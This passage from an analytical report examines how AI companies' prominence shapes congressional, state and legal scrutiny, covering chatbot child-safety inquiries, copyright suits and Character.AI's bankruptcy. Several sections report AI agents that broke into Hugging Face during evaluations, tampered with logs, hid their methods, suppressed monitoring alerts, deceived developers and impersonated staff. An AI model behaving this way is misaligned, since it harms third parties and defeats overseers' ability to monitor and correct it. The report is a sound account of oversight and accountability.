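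The FTC began a less public inquiry into OpenAI that summer. Few outsiders would have known what the agency was asking for if the *Washington Post* had not obtained the leaked 20-page demand in July 2023. The FTC asked for records about data security and about false statements that ChatGPT had made about people.

In July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research. They also asked whether it would stop enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticising it, and whether it would let the government test its next model before release. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked for copies of the company's employment and severance agreements, to check that they allowed staff to report problems to the authorities. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent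 the company questions about whistleblowers and conflicts of interest.

Altman responded publicly within about two weeks of the first letter. He repeated the 20% promise, confirmed that OpenAI had cancelled the restrictions on former employees, and said it was arranging to give a federal testing institute early access to its next model. OpenAI had already dropped most of the restrictions in May, after Piper's articles. Early access was more of a change, but Anthropic signed a similar agreement at the end of August without receiving the same letters, so the letters may have had little influence on OpenAI's decision.

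Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing on competition with China. Local 10's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* (2025) lists Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, a data-centre company, among the other witnesses. CoreWeave was not widely known, so a company can end up testifying because it is important to the subject. But such a hearing also gives companies a chance to ask for help, and a count of appearances would not distinguish it from an interrogation.

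### Chatbots and children

A company's fame is a weaker explanation for the inquiries into chatbots and children. In April 2025 Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to three makers of companion chatbots: Character Technologies (Character.AI), Chai Research and Luka (Replika). They asked what each company did to protect children, how well those measures worked and how it trained its models. They did not write to OpenAI, Google or Meta. The senators probably looked for similar products because parents had already sued Character Technologies over harm to their children.

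The larger companies came under pressure that August, after Reuters published Meta's rules for its chatbots. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, announced an investigation of Meta. In September parents testified before his subcommittee about the deaths and injuries of children who had used ChatGPT and Character.AI. Two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025), Hawley demanded documents from Altman. In the letter, which his office published in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Hawley wrote that more than 70% of American children were using AI chatbots.

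Cassidy (2025), another Republican senator, asked OpenAI whether it could verify users' ages. He cited the Reuters story about Meta, so the exposure of one company led to questions for another. Workplace-safety press releases have a similar effect on nearby sites, though here the attention spread to an even more famous company.

In its information orders of 11 September 2025, the FTC asked how companies make money from chatbot companions, test them for harm to children and use what children tell the chatbots. In December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to a broader group of companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions, and expressed particular concern for children. The table shows which companies each group of officials approached.

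| Company | Senators' letters, April 2025 | FTC orders, September 2025 | Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character Technologies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chai | Yes | No | Yes |
| Luka (Replika) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nomi AI | No | No | Yes |
| Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snap | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Apple, Microsoft, Perplexity | No | No | Yes |

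Small companies received some attention, but all except Character Technologies received only letters. The FTC used its compulsory power on the companies that most people had heard of. The attorneys general also listed Luka and Replika as separate companies, although Luka makes Replika, which suggests they may have known less about small companies than about large ones such as Google.

Some companies changed their products. On the day the parents testified, Altman announced that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages. In October 2025 Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a much bigger change for a company with so many young users. But the company was also facing lawsuits and a possible federal ban, so it's hard to say how much the letters and the FTC order mattered.

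State officials have since moved closer to enforcement. In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of xAI. Later that week, he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop the creation of sexual images of children and of people who had not consented (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The letter is not a court order, but Bonta has the power to sue.

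### Questions after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier. OpenAI's fame therefore can't explain how the breach became public, but it may help explain the number of officials who then asked about it.

OpenAI was already under investigation. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that New York's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in June on behalf of 42 states. The next table lists the main inquiries about the incident over the following weeks.

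| Date in 2026 | Sender | Request | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 July | Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing | None given |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | An account of the incident | – |
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | Public release of the logs and answers to 23 questions | 24 August |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena with 16 requests | 14 September |
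| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal, Democrat | Answers to seven questions | 24 September |
| 9 September | Senator Hawley, Republican | Records and answers to 16 questions | 1 October |
| 10 September | Senator Van Hollen, Democrat | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately |

The bipartisan request for a briefing, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), concerned OpenAI's failure to stop the agents in real time. The 29 House Democrats asked for much more information in their letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), including when OpenAI first learned of the breach, whether anyone had warned it, how often its internal models had exceeded their permissions in the past year, and what it still did not know.

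OpenAI replied to the House Democrats on 31 August, a week late. Greg Casar, who had led the letter, linked to the reply in his own response, which called it insufficient and listed nine matters it left unresolved (Casar, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but did not count or describe them. It neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, and it had not released the logs.

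Much of the reply referred Casar to material already public, including OpenAI's report and outside assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had published its report on 26 August, two days after Casar's first deadline. Political pressure may have influenced the report's timing or content, but OpenAI also had customers to reassure.

The outside assessments were also limited. According to Casar, OpenAI gave the investigators six days of supervised access, and they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Yet agents had been using message boards since May.

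Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information. He also asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 messages that agents seemed to have posted on an abandoned German website. Outside researchers had found those messages without a subpoena or any help from Congress.

Legislators' letters are not always reliable. Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI gave the investigators data on only one week of the operation, but the dates Casar gave cover more than two weeks. One of them may have confused the length of the investigators' visit with the period they studied. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI was testing it internally.

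Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that Hawley's letter opened a formal investigation. He accused OpenAI of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour and of having "redacted many important details", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded publicly to Hawley and Van Hollen by saying it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. It's unclear whether OpenAI later answered Hawley or Blumenthal privately.

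Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. He had been more willing to see senators in July, when he was meeting them to discuss upcoming models, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that he was also pushing for the quick release of his latest model. A famous chief executive can therefore meet senators privately and still avoid their questions in public, unless a committee issues a subpoena.

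In Altman's absence, the senators questioned outsiders. Chris Painter, METR's president, described how agents had tried to interfere with logs and hide how they had completed their tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways that people could not fully understand. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, suggested making developers strictly liable, without proof of intent, when their agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The senators probably learned a good deal about AI agents, but Painter's main figures had been public since August. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that companies might never report many such incidents.

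### Which investigations followed

State attorneys general did more than Congress to compel answers. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* traces six of the 16 requests in Alabama's subpoena almost word for word to the letter from the 15 attorneys general. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives the subpoena's deadline as 14 September. Documents produced under a subpoena do not automatically become public. California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that the state had sued OpenAI over the incident.

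The House Democrats also wanted AI executives to testify under oath. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. Someone had notified the FBI of the breach, but no federal agency seems to have announced its own investigation. In September, Casar was still asking whether OpenAI had shared any information with law enforcement.

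On 10 August, the same day as Casar's first letter, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development and warning that the Senate would act if they did not. TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) reports that all three companies had recently disclosed that a model had gone rogue. Anthropic's model had tried to deceive real developers into approving malicious code. OpenAI had already said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, but it launched Astra on 3 September.

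All the inquiries in the table above went to OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta are also famous. This is probably because OpenAI's incident was the most serious. A fair test of whether fame attracts official attention would need a similar break-in by an obscure developer's agents.

Between 10 August and 9 September, the House Democrats, Alabama's attorney general, Blumenthal and Hawley sent OpenAI a total of 62 numbered questions and requests. This is good evidence that officials were paying attention to the company, but many of the questions overlap, and the total doesn't show how much the officials learned. The earlier worked example gave each investigation an independent chance of finding something. These inquiries were less independent, because several officials were asking about the same press reports and OpenAI could give them all the same vague answer. Letters about AI also cover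 subjects other than safety, such as the industry's influence on the White House and the links between DeepSeek and the Chinese government that a House committee examined in 2025, so counting them all as safety scrutiny would exaggerate the total.

### Advertising after hearings

Companies can respond to a hearing by trying to change what voters think of them. In 2018, after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about privacy, Facebook ran a campaign promising to "do more to keep you safe".

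Cuny, Kim and Mehta (2022), in *Political Costs and Strategic Corporate Communication*, tested whether this is common. They studied advertising in American counties from 2015 to 2019, when 213 corporations testified to Congress 450 times. They looked for industries whose members had testified at least three times in a year, because one or two appearances might have been friendly. They then compared advertising in areas represented by the politicians who oversaw those hearings with advertising elsewhere.

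Advertising rose everywhere after repeated hearings, but the increase was 132% larger in areas represented by the politicians overseeing the industry. If an industry spent an extra $100,000 in an ordinary county, it would spend about an extra $232,000 in a comparable county represented by one of those politicians. The difference was greater when a chief executive had testified, when the politicians used more hostile language, and in election years.

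Politicians may join committees that oversee companies in their own areas, and those companies might advertise locally anyway. Cuny and colleagues excluded such areas in several ways and still found the effect. Their evidence fits the political cost hypothesis, since companies would be unlikely to spend this money if they thought hearings were harmless. They did not test whether the advertising made legislation less likely.

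They also measured advertising by whole industries, so they can't show whether concentrated industries advertise more. Olson's argument suggests they would, since a campaign that calms voters about AI in general also benefits developers that don't pay for it.

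## Lawsuits against large AI developers

A company can ignore a senator's letter, but it will normally lose a lawsuit by default if it doesn't respond. Most people who sue can't pay for a lawsuit in advance, so they depend on lawyers who take their fee from the winnings. A defendant's wealth therefore affects whether a case is brought.

### Why plaintiffs look for defendants who can pay

American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client recovers, often about a third. Suppose a case would cost a law firm $2 million in time and expert witnesses and has a 40% chance of success. With a one-third fee, the firm breaks even on average only if a win brings in $15 million. If the company being sued could pay at most $5 million, the firm's expected fee is about $670,000, so a sensible lawyer would turn the case down however badly the company had behaved.

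Class actions help when many people have each lost too little to sue alone. A few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and the lawyers' fee comes out of the total amount recovered. This works only if the defendant can pay that amount.

Plaintiffs can also add a wealthy partner as a co-defendant, such as an investor or supplier that helped build the product. In some states, one liable defendant may have to pay the whole award if the others can't. Plaintiffs still have to prove that the partner shares the blame, which can be much harder than proving that the product did harm.

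Some plaintiffs care less about money. State attorneys general don't work for a share of the award, and the nonprofit Tech Justice Law Project helped bring the first suit over a death linked to Character.AI.

### How discovery works and who sees the results

In discovery, each side can demand the other's documents, written answers and sworn interviews, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

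The public has not seen those conversations. Companies usually hand over sensitive material under a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers read it but not publish it. The material becomes public only if someone files it with the court or presents it at trial, and a judge can still seal it. The publishers' latest major brief in the same case is 76 pages long, and PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) notes that the full version is under seal and the public can read only a redacted one.

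A settlement can end a lawsuit before trial. The plaintiffs get their money sooner, and the company avoids having its staff questioned in open court. Wealthy companies attract lawsuits, but they can also afford to pay extra to settle, which can keep the results private.

### The main cases

The table shows where the largest cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Status | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
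| Authors against Anthropic | Settled, with final approval in July 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft | Awaiting a ruling on whether to decide the case without a trial | Undecided |
| Families and other users against OpenAI | More than a dozen private suits by October 2026 | Undecided |
| Families against Character.AI and Google | Settled in January 2026 | Undisclosed |
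| States against OpenAI over harm to users | Florida sued in June 2026 and eight states in October | Undecided |
| California against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident | Filed on 16 November 2026 | Undecided |

In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on pirated books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was lawful but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" was not. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that damages at trial could have run into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

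The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. Few writers would sue an AI company for $3,000, so without a class action most would probably have received nothing. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees and got a little over $101 million, less than 7% of the settlement.

The size of the pirate library became public largely because of the suit. Alsup's ruling also described how Anthropic bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files, so the case changed its conduct as well as costing it money. But the settlement cancelled the trial, where its staff would have had to explain their decisions in public.

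The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power, in December 2023. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers in the case now claim infringement of 10.8 million works. American copyright law often allows damages of at least $750 per infringed work. If a court treated all 10.8 million as separate, qualifying works, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. The real figure could be far lower, because a court may count many articles as one work, and OpenAI may win outright. The US government has told the court that it agrees with OpenAI about training.

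This case shows how much discovery can find. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026) lists what the publishers say they learned:

- From 2019 to 2022 Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine, under the code name Project Taxi.
- Microsoft later built and ran a web crawler for OpenAI, called Project Mango, and told its staff to keep it secret.
- An OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall".
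- OpenAI's software removed copyright notices from more than 99% of the articles in dispute.

These are one side's descriptions of documents that the public mostly can't read. The price OpenAI paid for the index and crawler is still redacted, as is the number of pages the crawler collected. But two of the most closely watched companies in the world seem to have kept these projects out of public view for years.

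In the lawsuit covered by World IP Review's *New York Times reframes OpenAI suit, sharpens focus on Microsoft*, the publishers are pressing some claims against Microsoft alone while they wait for a ruling on whether to punish OpenAI over its conduct in the case. Their choice may have little to do with who can pay, even though it might look like another example of plaintiffs pursuing the richer defendant.

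Discovery mattered less at the start of the wrongful-death suits. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and quoted from months of his conversations with ChatGPT. They already had those conversations and could have given them to a reporter without suing, even if a tiny company had made the chatbot. But they could not see how OpenAI had tested the product or what its staff knew. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and it filed its transcripts under seal.

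Eight states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI defends its protections for young users. The suits are too recent for discovery to have revealed much.

### California's suit of 16 November

California's suit has already produced the kind of figure that House Democrats requested from OpenAI in August but did not get. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

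If those figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents at a company that legislators, reporters and outside evaluators had been questioning all summer. This supports the idea that famous companies attract forceful investigators, but it also suggests that attention alone had not made the other incidents public.

Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of California's unfair competition law. A thousand violations would cost the two entities $5 million in total, a small sum for OpenAI, so the court order and the claim on profits probably matter more. The penalties would become serious if the court counted a separate violation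 for each of millions of users.

OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is partly right that OpenAI was singled out, although its agents had carried out an unusually serious attack. Bonta also cited OpenAI's own October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that studied its agents less, or published less about them, would have given him less to cite. Lawsuits can therefore discourage the voluntary openness that other forms of scrutiny rely on.

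### Character.AI

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. Character.AI remained a separate company.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long romantic and sexual relationship with an AI character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, and other families followed. Google said it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models, but in May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the claims against it, which allowed Garcia to continue suing one of the richest companies in the world.

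Both companies settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. They did not disclose the terms, including how much the families received and what share Google paid. There was no trial, so no jury decided whether a licensing deal and a shared history made Google responsible.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court filing in which a coalition of attorneys general cited Kentucky's suit against Character.AI. According to Kentucky, the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that the attorneys general say 2.1 million accounts belong to minors.

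Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal costs. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to the chief executive's court declaration, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The declaration also states that by August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

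Character.AI also tried to hide who was behind the leading bidder for its app, but the bankruptcy court made it reveal the name. The bidder, a newly created company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, is backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Forty-two attorneys general have tried to block the sale because of the data it would include.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction in December. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the bid as just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Both sales still need the court's approval, and a hearing is due on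 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer could then acquire the app without the company's debts to people it had harmed. Those people would have to claim against whatever money the sale raised.

### What the families might have recovered without Google

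Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt when it filed for bankruptcy. Suppose that ten families had no claim against Google and waited until the bankruptcy, and that each had a valid claim for $20 million. Suppose also that the sales raise $45 million in cash, the bankruptcy costs $10 million, and the other creditors are owed exactly $50 million and rank equally with the families. That would leave $35 million to cover $250 million of claims, so each family would get $2.8 million, or 14 cents on the dollar.

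A lawyer on a one-third fee would earn about $930,000 from each family, less than half of the $2 million that the lawyer in the earlier example would have spent, even though these cases are certain to succeed. If some lenders had security over the company's assets, they would be paid first and the families might get almost nothing.

The actual families settled nine months before the bankruptcy, when Character.AI could still pay something and may have had insurance, so they might have done reasonably well without Google. But Character.AI was already losing money quickly, and a company in that position can make a low offer and threaten bankruptcy if the plaintiffs hold out for more.

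Character.AI was never rich, but it was famous enough to attract lawsuits, hearings and investigations. Google's money made a large payment possible. The company's history therefore separates the effects of visibility from those of wealth more clearly than most.

### Companies too poor to deter

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, shows that a company will take too little care and do too much that is risky if it could cause more harm than its assets can cover. The company can't lose more than it owns, so it treats a disaster that would cost others $100 million as if it cost only the value of those assets. It also has little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people.

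If a developer has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, a $200,000 safety measure that halves that chance prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a developer with only $5 million can lose no more than that, so the measure reduces its own expected loss by just $25,000. Under strict liability, where a developer pays for any harm it causes, it will buy the measure only if it has at least $40 million.

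A negligence rule reduces this problem. If the safety measure counts as reasonable care, a developer that buys it owes nothing if something goes wrong, so the measure removes its whole expected loss instead of half. The developer then needs only $20 million in assets for the measure to be worth buying. The strict liability that Paul Ohm suggested to the Senate would therefore work best against rich developers.

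Concentration helps most with harms that a large company could pay for but a small one could not. A fragmented field might consist of fifty developers with $1 billion each. Any of them could pay damages for a wrongful death, but none could have paid Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A catastrophe could bankrupt even today's largest developers.

### Whether liability pushes hazards towards small companies

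If small companies can escape liability, large ones may leave dangerous work to them. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this effect by comparing American industries between 1967 and 1980, using workers' exposure to carcinogens as a measure of hazard. Cancers caused by such exposure take decades to appear, by which time a small company may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%.

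That effect is very large, and it has other possible explanations. Ringleb and Wiggins counted companies and did not track whether particular hazards moved from large firms to small ones. Environmental and workplace regulation also grew in those years, and regulators often treat small businesses more leniently. *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) found that air-pollution rules shifted polluting industries towards smaller, independent plants. Regulation may therefore explain some of what looks like an escape from lawsuits.

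A cleaner test comes from a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. This suggests that the threat of legal claims against a wealthy partner, like the families' claims against Google, can affect how the smaller company behaves.

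Boomhower (2019) studied the reverse change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Texas began to require oil and gas producers to post a bond guaranteeing money to clean up their wells. Before then, a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state to pay for the cleanup. The rule applied to each company from the date it had to renew its paperwork, so Boomhower could compare companies already covered with those not yet covered.

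About 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. The small companies that stayed cut production and caused less environmental damage, and much of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

This is the best evidence here that companies unable to pay behave worse, but it only partly supports the case for concentration. Texas got the small producers to behave better by making them put up money, and most stayed in business. A legislature could require AI developers to carry insurance, however many there are. But insurers would need to price the risk, and they have far more experience with oil wells than with AI agents.

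### Why the number of lawsuits misleads

Lawsuit counts, like other counts of scrutiny, need to be adjusted for the number of users. OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harm in October 2026. At the same rate per user, a chatbot with 20 million users, about a fiftieth of ChatGPT's total, would face about a quarter of a suit on average. Most companies of that size would face no suits, even if their products were as dangerous as ChatGPT.

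Character.AI had roughly 20 million monthly users and faced several suits over deaths and self-harm, a much higher rate per user than OpenAI's. Its characters may have been more dangerous, or its users may have been younger. It also had a famous first case and a wealthy co-defendant, which would have encouraged other families and their lawyers to sue.

Cases that lawyers turn down leave no public record. A company with a dangerous product may never face a lawsuit if it has no money, while a rich company may face a weak claim because it might pay to settle. Some suits concern conduct that safety advocates would welcome, such as the one chatbot subscribers filed in September over AI leaders' support for slowing down.

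## Harms from little-known AI firms

Many of the small companies that lawyers have no reason to sue are also unknown to reporters and legislators. Some have done serious harm, and their histories show who noticed it, how long that took and whether anyone stopped it.

### Six obscure companies

Clearview AI, which started in 2017, sells a face-recognition app to the police. An officer uploads a photograph of a stranger, and the app finds other pictures of that person online. Hill (2020) revealed in *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* that the app searched more than three billion images, which the company claimed to have copied from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and many other websites. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using the app without public scrutiny, according to an extract in Vumetric's *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition* (2020). The people in the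 photographs could hardly have complained, because they didn't know the database existed. Within a week of Hill's article in the *New York Times*, New Jersey's attorney general told the state's police to stop using the app.

ClothOff is an app that turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Victims and their families brought it to public attention in September 2023, after boys in a Spanish town had used such images against girls they knew. According to New Jersey 101.5, a later lawsuit put the number of Spanish victims at 21, aged 11 to 17. After the Spanish case, reporters took several more months to find out who ran the app, whose operators had used AI to invent a chief executive. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) connected ClothOff to three similar sites and showed that it disguised its sales as gaming content. A six-month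 investigation by The Guardian traced the app to Belarus and Russia.

Chai is an app for talking to AI characters. In March 2023 a Belgian widow told the newspaper La Libre that her husband had killed himself after six weeks of intense conversations with one of them, called Eliza (*Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, 2023). When he mentioned suicide, the chatbot encouraged him, according to The Markup (2023). Chai was obscure to the press and officials, but one of its founders said it had 5 million users, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence could put jobs in jeopardy*.

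GenNomis was an image generator from the South Korean company AI-NOMIS. In March 2025 Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, found nearly 100,000 of its files in a database without a password (vpnMentor's *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach* (2025)). The files included explicit images, some depicting children. The company closed the database after Fowler reported it but never replied, according to The Register.

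Fowler found a similar fault in 2026 at ClarityCheck, a people-search service that uses AI to match faces. The company had left more than 9 million image files open to anyone while assuring customers that their searches were private (Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people's faces* (2026)). The same researcher found both faults, so detection at firms like these may depend on very few people.

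Another case from 2026 involved Trajectory Labs, which tests the safety of other companies' models. In late October, AI agents in its tests tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated Epoch staff. Epoch had neither approved the first of these events nor been warned of it. It published its own account, which the AI Incident Database had listed by 15 November. As an AI research organisation, Epoch was better equipped than most victims would be to work out what had happened.

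### How long the harms stayed hidden

The table shows the time between the first known harm and the first major report. It also includes two cases that surfaced late at prominent companies.

| Company | Launch | First known harm | First major report | First official action | Outcome | Detection lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearview AI | 2017 | Police use by February 2019 | January 2020 | New Jersey police ban, January 2020 | Still operating | 11 months |
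| ClothOff | Early 2023 | By September 2023 | September 2023 | San Francisco lawsuit, August 2024 | Still online in early 2026 | At most about 7 months |
| Chai | About 2021 | Early 2023 | March 2023 | US senators' letter, April 2025 | Still operating, with changes | At least 6 weeks |
| GenNomis | Unknown | By 10 March 2025 | 31 March 2025 | None known | Went offline | At least 3 weeks |
| Trajectory Labs | Unknown | Late October 2026 | By 15 November 2026 | None known | Too early to say | Under 4 weeks |
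| Google (earthquake alerts) | 2020 | February 2023 | July 2023, confirmed July 2025 | None known | Google changed the system | 5 to 29 months |
| OpenAI (exit agreements) | 2015 | By April 2023 | May 2024 | US senators' letter, July 2024 | OpenAI withdrew most restrictions | At least 13 months |

Several of these dates are approximate. The figure for ClothOff is counted from the app's launch, on the assumption that the harm could have begun then, and the figure for Chai is counted from the Belgian man's first conversations. Clearview's lag would be more than two years if counted from the company's founding.

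Google's system uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes and warn people nearby. It badly underestimated the first of the two earthquakes that struck Turkey in February 2023, and failed to send its most urgent warning to millions of people. BBC reporters who visited the area that July could not find anyone who had received one. Google maintained that the system had worked, but acknowledged the failure two years later.

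The small companies' lags are no longer than Google's or OpenAI's, but this comparison can't show which group's harms surface more slowly, because the two large companies were included for cases that surfaced late. The kind of harm seems to matter more than company size. The harms that surfaced quickly mostly had victims who knew something had happened to them, such as the girls in Spain or the staff at Epoch AI. Clearview's victims didn't know, so the public didn't find out until an investigator did. A company's fame should help most in exposing hidden harms like Clearview's, because it gives investigators a reason to look.

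Officials acted long after victims and reporters had noticed the harms. San Francisco's city attorney sued ClothOff and other sites about 11 months after the Spanish case. American senators didn't write to Chai until two years after the Belgian death, and by then lawsuits against Character.AI had made companion chatbots a national issue. Australia made the earliest known compulsory demand to Chai in October 2025, about 31 months after the death became public. By contrast, members of Congress asked OpenAI for a briefing within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Officials also responded quickly to Clearview, but a long article in the *New York Times* had already made it famous.

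Small companies can go a long time without facing consequences, even when their harms are public knowledge. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reported that Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the Chai case "a grave precedent that must be taken very seriously". Even so, Chai seems to have faced no formal action for more than two years.

### What happened when a regulator asked

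Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has carried out one of the few systematic reviews of lesser-known AI companies. In October 2025 it required the companion chatbot makers Chai, Nomi, Chub AI and the much better-known Character.AI to explain how they protected children. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports their answers, which describe their practices between July and September that year.

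None of the four services had a reliable way to check users' ages. The three smaller services did worse than Character.AI on several other questions. Character.AI directed users to help when it detected references to self-harm, but Chai, Nomi and Chub AI did not. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

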